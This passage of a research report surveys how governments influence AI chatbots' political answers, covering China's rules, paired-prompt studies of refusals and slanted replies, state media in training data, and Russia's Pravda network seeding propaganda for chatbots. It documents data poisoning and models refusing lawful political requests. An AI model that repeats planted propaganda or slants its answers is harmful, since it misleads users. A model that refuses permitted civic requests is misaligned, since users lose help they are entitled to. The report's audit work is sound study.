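China has since added rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The main worry behind the rules, which many governments share, is that users will become emotionally dependent on these services. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes this dependence as an increasingly prominent risk, alongside information security.

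Article 8 of the new rules nevertheless has a long list of political prohibitions. According to Latham & Watkins, the list includes content that promotes "historical nihilism", violates socialist core values, or incites "group confrontation". Historical nihilism is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own, and the 2023 list did not mention it. Companion apps must therefore follow the Party's version of history, although this has little to do with emotional dependence.

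All these rules come from government agencies. China still has no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive law. The agency had already promised faster legislation in July, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

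Wang also announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and regular reviews of rules that no longer fit the technology. Wang does not mention political content in these remarks, which Zhou (2026) quotes at length in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*. A national law might give the existing prohibitions a firmer legal basis or leave them to the agencies.

### The government's case and the reply to it

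The Chinese government presents its rules as a way to develop AI safely. Article 1 of the 2023 Measures lists their aims as the "healthy development" of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to weighing development and security equally and to regulating in a "tolerant and cautious" way. The CAC described the rules on human-like chatbots in very similar terms, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

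In November, Wang made this case in more detail, linking regulation to public worries such as job losses, deepfakes, leaks of private data, discrimination by algorithms, and harm to children and the elderly. Wang also promised to lower the cost of compliance, give companies time to adapt to new rules, and set up "sandboxes" where they can test products under supervision. On this view, clear limits help the industry because companies know in advance what officials expect.

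Much of the standard supports this defence. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of an earlier draft, notes that several of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised internationally, while others, such as the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, are specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet.

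The defence is weakest for the rule against harming the nation's image. A leak of medical records harms someone whether or not the government is popular, but content that harms the nation's image may injure nobody. Praise for the government cannot break the rule, even if it is false, so the rule is viewpoint discrimination by Sunstein's distinction. The officials who decide what damages the national image also work for the government whose image is at stake. A company might welcome clear limits, but the 31 categories leave it guessing about the political questions on which a mistake is most dangerous.

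China could drop its ban on harming the nation's image and keep its useful rules on privacy, discrimination and emotional dependence. Users would lose none of the safety the government says it wants for them.

### Requests to 16 agencies in other countries

China publishes its demands, at least in general terms. In other countries, a government may make demands in a private letter or phone call to a company, and outsiders have few ways to find out about them. The Oversight Board tried to do so through freedom-of-information requests, which Asare-Kyei describes.

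The Board picked Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom partly by looking at social media companies' reports on government demands to remove posts, restrict accounts or hand over user data. It reasoned that governments that make such demands of social networks might also make them of AI companies. It also wanted countries from different regions that had a reasonable chance of answering a request for documents promptly.

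The Board asked about control over models' answers, and also whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts, data about those prompts, or the models' replies. It requested the legal basis for any such contact, along with figures and examples.

| Country | Agencies | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6, including the Supreme Federal Court and the Federal Police | All said they had no such information or no relevant policy |
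| Germany | 1, the Federal Network Agency | The same |
| India | 4, including the Election Commission and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Three gave the same reply, and the Election Commission refused |
| South Africa | 1, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | No formal response |
| United Kingdom | 4, including the Metropolitan Police and the media regulator Ofcom | Ofcom and the Home Office gave the same reply, one department cited cost, and the police would not confirm or deny holding most of the information |

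The public bodies gave quite different reasons for refusing. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and held to those reasons when the Board appealed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that answering would exceed the legal limit on costs. The Board narrowed its request, but Asare-Kyei reports that the department did not reply again. The Metropolitan Police cited national security and the risk of prejudicing investigations, among other reasons.

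These replies aren't good evidence of secret pressure. The twelve agencies that reported no information or policy may never have contacted an AI company, and police forces have reasons to protect their investigations that are unrelated to chatbots' political answers. The Election Commission's reply is more suggestive, because citing trade secrets suggests that it has relevant documents. But it may well deal with AI companies about polling dates and voter registration, and the companies might consider those dealings confidential.

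The replies do not rule out pressure either. "No information or no policy" combines two different answers, and an agency without a written policy could still have made a request. An official who complains to a company by phone may leave no record. The Board also reached only 16 agencies, all in countries with working disclosure laws, and governments that censor heavily are unlikely to answer such questions. Even a complete search would miss cases where a company restricts its model because it expects trouble, without any official having asked.

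Companies could fill some of these gaps, but so far they disclose little. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. These figures concern surveillance, and a government could change a model's answers without asking for anyone's data. OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, in which it says it considers the effects on human rights. The company says it may tell users about such a request unless the law forbids it, but it doesn't promise to.

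## How do models built under Chinese rules answer political questions?

Chinese models refuse or reframe questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models do, although the gap varies widely with the company, the language and the task. It is harder to link that gap to the government's rules, because a model may refuse for other reasons. Suppose a user asks a Chinese model to help organise a petition in Chengdu about pension reform, and it declines. The developer may have trained it not to help with protests in China, or it may be cautious about political organising anywhere. If the user asks who a certain dissident is, a poor answer may also result from a lack of information about that person.

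Testers separate these explanations with paired prompts, requests that are identical except for one feature. If a model refuses to help with a petition in Chengdu but helps with the same petition in Toulouse, a general tendency to refuse petitions can't be the reason. If American models also refuse the Chengdu version, the cause may be a concern shared by developers everywhere, such as the safety of the person asking. To test for ignorance, researchers can ask harmless questions about the same country, or check whether facts missing from the model's answer appear in its reasoning.

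### Refusals, short answers and errors

Pan and Xu used easier questions and included American models for comparison. They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question 100 times.

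Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy were less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Errors are also hard to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That answer hides the truth, but a weak model might have made it up because its training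 data rarely mentioned him. In a reply that looks more political, a model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng wrote that no official information in China described him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.

Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive topics, on which the government allows discussion or publishes its own account. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics, so weak technology or general caution cannot fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had shaped them, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

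Three of the four Chinese models are from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date. The tests also bypassed the companies' consumer apps. When the researchers tried the services by hand, they found that some censorship affected whole conversations or accounts, which their figures do not capture.

### Words that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Ignorance is easier to rule out with a reasoning model, because its written reasoning can show that it has information about a subject. In early 2025, researchers for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics as social issues in China. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have deleted. The researchers also chose 20 baseline topics from outside China, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II and internet censorship in Iran.

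Only 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 topics (about 11 percent), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This omission happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment.

The 1.9 percent can't be compared directly with the 36 percent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because Pan and Xu counted polite apologies as refusals, while the 1.9 percent covers only errors and blanks. The prompts also differed, and a request for comment leaves more room for a vague reply than a factual question does.

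None of the 20 baseline topics produced a blank or an answer without the topic's words, but 20 is a small sample. If the true rate of missing words were 11 percent for these topics too, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance of seeing no cases. A finer measure, the share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, did show a statistically significant difference. The researchers tested no model from outside China, so it is unclear how often an ordinary reasoning model drops such words. An answer may also discuss a topic without using those words.

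The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's own. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" were often missing from R1's answers, while "innovation" and "enhance" were more common. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, uses "innovation" and "enhance" often, but so would a company's annual report.

### The same petition in Chengdu and Toulouse

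Liu and colleagues made the fullest use of paired prompts. They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and peaceful activity. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy, or invented towns. Only the place names and the name of the government differed. Half the requests were for help organising other people, for instance in a boycott or a strike, and half were for research and writing that the user would do alone. The requests were also split evenly between supporting and opposing a government policy.

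The Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers also tested two small open-weight models, which are not in the table.

| Requests in English | Refusals by the Chinese models | Refusals by the American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
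| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Research and writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and recommended official channels.

The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because organising a protest there can be dangerous. If the Chinese models refuse partly for the same reason, that could explain some of their 62-point gap in refusals between China and a foreign democracy. The American models' gap is 23 points, so the shared reason would leave 39 points unexplained.

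Liu and colleagues also examined which kinds of political requests the models refuse. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors leave much criticism online but delete posts that could lead to collective action. The Chinese models partly followed this pattern. They refused 24 percent of requests that only expressed support for the government, but 54 percent of requests to organise people in its support. They refused 42 percent of requests that only expressed opposition and 66 percent of requests to organise it. The models were therefore more likely to refuse to help organise support for the government than to refuse to express opposition to it.

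Requests to organise people raised the refusal rate by only 8 points when the subject was apolitical, such as a charity book drive for a library, so organising in itself was not the main cause of refusals.

The 42 percent refusal rate for solitary criticism departs from the social-media pattern, since this kind of speech organises nobody. That figure pools all three settings, and the rate for criticism of the Chinese government alone is probably higher, because the models refused much more often on China in general.

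When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points compared with 27 in English. But the gap between China and a foreign country shrank by 42 points. The models deflected much more in Chinese, and deflections did not count as refusals. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the gap widened again but was still smaller than in English.

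A broader comparison in the same study gave a much weaker result. The researchers compared how often Chinese and American models refused plainly harmful requests, some political (such as rigging an election) and some not. The gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance. The extra gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Average refusal rates depend heavily on which models are tested, whereas paired prompts compare each model with itself.

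### From refusal to reframing

Counting refusals misses answers that are fluent but slanted. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and slanted answers separately in nine models that interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the Hong Kong protests, along with altered images and questions without pictures, and collected 21,708 replies in Chinese and English. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply advanced the Chinese government's account. One reply that did so described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade".

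Alibaba's Qwen models changed markedly over four generations:

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank saw the same shift in text-only Qwen models but asked only 16 questions, so the larger study makes the finding much more credible. The larger study doesn't establish why the shift happened. The newer models are slightly larger, and the latest has a different architecture. The newer models also write about four times as much, which gives them more room for official phrases. All four models come from one company, so other Chinese developers' models may have changed differently.

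Automated audits that look for refusals would miss most of this change. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of the slanted replies.

Omissions were a poor sign of censorship, because small models often fail to recognise what is in a picture. About 85 percent of replies got a fact wrong or left out something the researchers expected, and the two non-Chinese models did so slightly more often than the Chinese ones. In replies that advanced the official account, 57 percent of the failures involved invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13 percent in other replies. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because relabelling was one of the things the judges looked for when deciding whether a reply advanced the official account.

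Whether a model recognizes a subject seems to matter more than what the image shows. When the researchers reduced a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike to a silhouette, 9 of 54 replies still advanced the official account, while silhouettes of a cat and a child produced no such replies. The models gave slanted answers 36.5 percent of the time when a subject was named in writing, compared with 9.8 percent when they saw a picture of the same subject.

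The comparison by country is less certain. Chinese models slanted their replies 3.2 times as often as the two non-Chinese models by Claude's labels, but only 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. Two non-Chinese models are also too few to establish the size of the difference. Language had a more consistent effect. Every model, including those from outside China, slanted its replies more often in Chinese. As judges, Claude and GPT-5.5 each missed more than half of the slanted replies that the human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

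Ko's Taiwan benchmark contains blunter examples, in which models give official phrases instead of answers. The benchmark puts ten questions to 17 models in Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", and its service returned an error when Ko asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day. R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to convey the "One China principle" accurately.

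However, a low score on this benchmark does not by itself show censorship. Ko required answers to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and failed any that contained certain phrases, including "One China principle", so a model could fail for explaining Beijing's position without endorsing it. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five in Chinese and six in English. Only two of the 17 models, both from OpenAI, passed every question.

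### Differences between developers

At least one Chinese company besides MiniMax had a model that differed from the others. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts for foreign propaganda campaigns. A model that avoids all talk of politics would look very safe on such a test, so they added two control sets. One had 50 harmless factual claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and the other had 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They asked for posts about each claim in four ways and counted how often the model wrote one that kept the claim intact.

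| Model | Developer | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

Ten of the 19 models in the full comparison fell by less than 10 points. The claims are not closely matched, since an allegation of mass detention is much more serious than a fact about the Olympics, and a cautious model may add caveats to it. This could explain drops like GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 points, but it is unlikely to explain the drops of 55 to 78 points in the DeepSeek and Moonshot models.

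GLM 5.2 is the most surprising case, because Zhipu is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, yet its model fell by less than any of OpenAI's. Zhipu may apply most of its restrictions through filters on its own services, or train them mainly into Chinese-language replies, as Frank's results suggest for its older GLM-Z1. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English and through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, so a user of Zhipu's own app in Beijing might get quite different answers.

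The controls make a good safety score harder to interpret for models from the other Chinese developers. Kimi K3 wrote posts that kept propaganda claims intact only 25 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates outside Anthropic. The rate may be low partly because the model avoids political topics that are sensitive in China, whether or not the claims about them are harmful.

### Tests by the US government

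The US government also grades Chinese models. Officials from the State and Commerce Departments asked them standard questions in Chinese and English and scored the answers, according to a memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. The public results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though this ratio doesn't show how common such answers were.

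CAISI's next test used a clearer score, the average share of the Party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported a score of about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and found that their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The difference between the two results may come from the choice of models, from filters in the chatbots that an open-weight model lacks, or both.

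CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That same summer the department had circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), though other officials later stopped the plan. An agency in this position might choose questions on which Chinese models do badly. The exact figures therefore deserve more caution, but there is little reason to doubt the direction of the result, because CAISI's main finding agrees with those of independent researchers.

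The US government's interests may also affect what it publishes. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 about press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". Two of its 2026 evaluations are consistent with the reports. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. For these two models, the figures on political content come from outside researchers such as Quelle and colleagues.

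### Ordered, anticipated or learned

None of these researchers could see the companies' training records or dealings with officials. When a Chinese model refuses a question, an official may have demanded the refusal, the company may have added it to avoid trouble, or the model may have learned it from censored text. The refusal would be a directed answer only in the first two cases.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu say its roots in academic research could also explain its openness. They present their whole study as suggestive, not as proof that regulation caused the refusals.

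Liu and colleagues could rule out the explanation that models refuse solitary criticism because they mistake it for mobilisation, since the models could usually tell the two apart when asked to classify them. Three explanations remain: developers may block too much because they are penalised only for blocking too little, ordinary safety training may also make models refuse political requests, or the training data may be slanted. Safety training alone doesn't explain well why a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses the same one in China. The experiment can't separate the other two explanations, and all three may contribute.

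The evidence of intent is strongest when a company blocks a request before the model can answer. In Quelle and colleagues' test, Moonshot's service rejected 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China with a content-filter error. Somebody has to set up such a filter, so training data cannot be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether officials supplied the forbidden topics or Moonshot chose them.

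Other refusals look like accidents. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Probably no official ordered this refusal, since the Chinese government presumably welcomes tourists there.

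## Can a government influence models it does not control?

A government can influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company, because the model learns from text that the government has helped to shape. Many models are also more likely to refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism, even when the user lives elsewhere. Russia appears to be publishing propaganda specifically for chatbots to find, though with less success than early reports suggested.

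### From a newspaper script to a foreign model

Suppose the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department writes an account of a party meeting and has newspapers print it. Other websites copy the articles, and a program that gathers web pages for AI training saves the copies. An American company then trains a model on those pages. Nobody in Beijing has spoken to the company, but its training data contains many copies of the department's account, and censors have deleted much of what critics wrote. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue to keep their articles out of training data.

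Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this chain in six studies, published as *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They first collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of text with the collected articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

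This is 12 times the number of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia or copy its text. The researchers also report a ratio of 41, which overstates the gap because it counts copies of the state's wording anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text.

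Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in commercial models. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The GPT and Claude models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they reproduced phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the material in training, but the test doesn't measure how much it affected their answers.

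To measure that effect, the third study gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. One version was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to questions about China with the original model's. If the training had made no difference, the retrained model's answer would have been more favourable to China's government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time for questions in Chinese. The other texts had the same effect, but weaker.

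The researchers also asked each version, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages replied that it is. The model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

Only this one of the six studies changed the training text and observed the result, so it gives the best evidence of cause and effect. But it may exaggerate the size of the effect, because the state's articles came at the end of training, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last.

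### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

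When AI models did the judging, the figures for China were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, and 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Each company's larger model showed the stronger effect, so greater capability did not remove it.

The fifth study found the same tendency with real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of political conversations with ChatGPT, half the users asked for help with writing, often a school essay or something for work, so a slant in the replies could reach people who never used the chatbot.

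Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China even without state influence. The sixth study addressed this possibility by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. It used 6,051 prompts about countries, institutions and leaders, and measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. The Claude models showed little difference between languages in the countries with the freest press, where the GPT models were sometimes slightly more critical in the local language.

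This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ in other ways that could explain it. Many have less text online, and people who fear punishment may praise the government without being told to. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so a generally warmer tone in some languages probably doesn't explain it.

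The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, and the team repeated its tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the team's article for the website Good Authority, reports the same pattern in an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. Someone in Paris who asks in Vietnamese may therefore get a more favourable account of Vietnam's government than someone who asks in English.

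*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, explains that a panel of six AI models judged GPT-5.5's answers and that the researchers excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5 percent of the prompts, so excluding them can hardly have changed its result. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, so its remaining answers are a poorer guide to how it treats sensitive subjects.

### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

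In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether a country's speech laws affect users elsewhere. Working only in English and from Australia, it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, included for comparison, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

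The models refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. This estimate is rough because the sample has only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 27.

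The average also hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused about equally often for both groups, but their answers differed. They were more likely to tell users to support a permissive government than a restrictive one, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to join a protest when the government was restrictive. This advice against protesting did not always reflect approval of the government. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 133 of the 232 answers that discouraged protest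 against restrictive governments, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones.

A few models that rarely refuse account for most of these differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast produced most of the gap on whether to support a government, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models produced most of the one on protest. Whenever the DeepSeek models answered the question about protesting against the Chinese authorities, they advised against protesting.

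The Board warns that models may be extending one country's speech restrictions to users in another, which it calls "censorship-by-proxy". It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer, legal in Australia, about events in China. Its experiment did not test quite this case, because the flyer prompt placed the protest in the country the flyer was about. It could be reasonable for a model to be more cautious about flyers to be handed out in Riyadh than in Brisbane.

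### Why the models refused

The Board says it cannot identify the cause, because it saw only the models' replies, and several stages of development could produce the same refusal. Its results still make some explanations more likely than others.

A slant in the training text does not explain the refusals well. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive country, it advised against doing so, nearly always citing human rights, so it had evidently learned plenty of criticism of such authorities. Training text could contribute in another way, by teaching a model to associate certain rulers with prison sentences. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned penalties for insulting the monarchy in its reasoning on almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings. But it wrote every flyer against President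 Erdogan, even though Turkey also punishes such criticism.

Caution about users' safety fits more of the evidence, including the higher refusal rate for flyers than for poems and the frequent mentions of risk. It doesn't explain why requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, were refused more often than those about one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive, whether or not the user would be in danger.

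Company policy must matter too, since Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. All six developers tell their users not to break local laws. If a company rewards its model for declining requests that might be illegal somewhere, the model could learn to refuse an Australian user's request because Thai law forbids it.

Official pressure is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Asare-Kyei reports that none of the agencies that answered the Board's separate freedom-of-information requests disclosed any such pressure. Google's two models also behaved very differently, although the company faces the same governments with both. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against the king of Cambodia, a small country with little obvious leverage over Google or Meta. The most likely explanation is cautious post-training combined with each model's training text about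 the country. The Board similarly suggests that post-training probably causes the more consistent behaviour and that training text causes some of the weaker differences.

### Planting text for chatbots to find

China's scripted news is meant for Chinese readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach AI models more than people, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how the developers of a European model removed Russian propaganda from its training text. Researchers call this tactic of writing for AI models "LLM grooming".

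The network became widely known in March 2025 through a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Axios covered the report in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. According to Ridl, a site that analyses Russian politics, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda pages.

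In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots supported false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to label it disinformation.

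The researchers also suggest that the citations may result from what they call "data voids", topics with little reliable reporting. Almost all of the citations came in response to very specific questions on such topics, including supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. On this view, a chatbot cites Pravda because its search finds nothing better, and most users will never ask such a question.

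But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because anyone can create one by inventing an event that no honest reporter has covered. GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russia falsely claimed to have captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When researchers for GDI asked Mistral Large about the village eight times, some answers stated the capture as fact, while at least one stated that there was no evidence for it.

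Across all its questions of this kind, GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of those cases and Mistral in 48 percent, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's. These rates are high, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

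The think tank Demos chose claims from a single source, a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 AI answers supported or strengthened the claims, while 52 percent rebutted them. Another 31 percent used the organisation's material without saying where it came from.

In the largest and most reassuring test, Greene and Shapiro (2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models gave the Kremlin's view of events, they challenged it more than half the time.

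| Test | Subjects | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims from Pravda sites | 450 | About a third repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Claims from Pravda sites, some widely debunked | 416 | 5% supported them |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or strengthened them |
| GDI, 2026 | Contested claims with little other coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated them, often with a warning |
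| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

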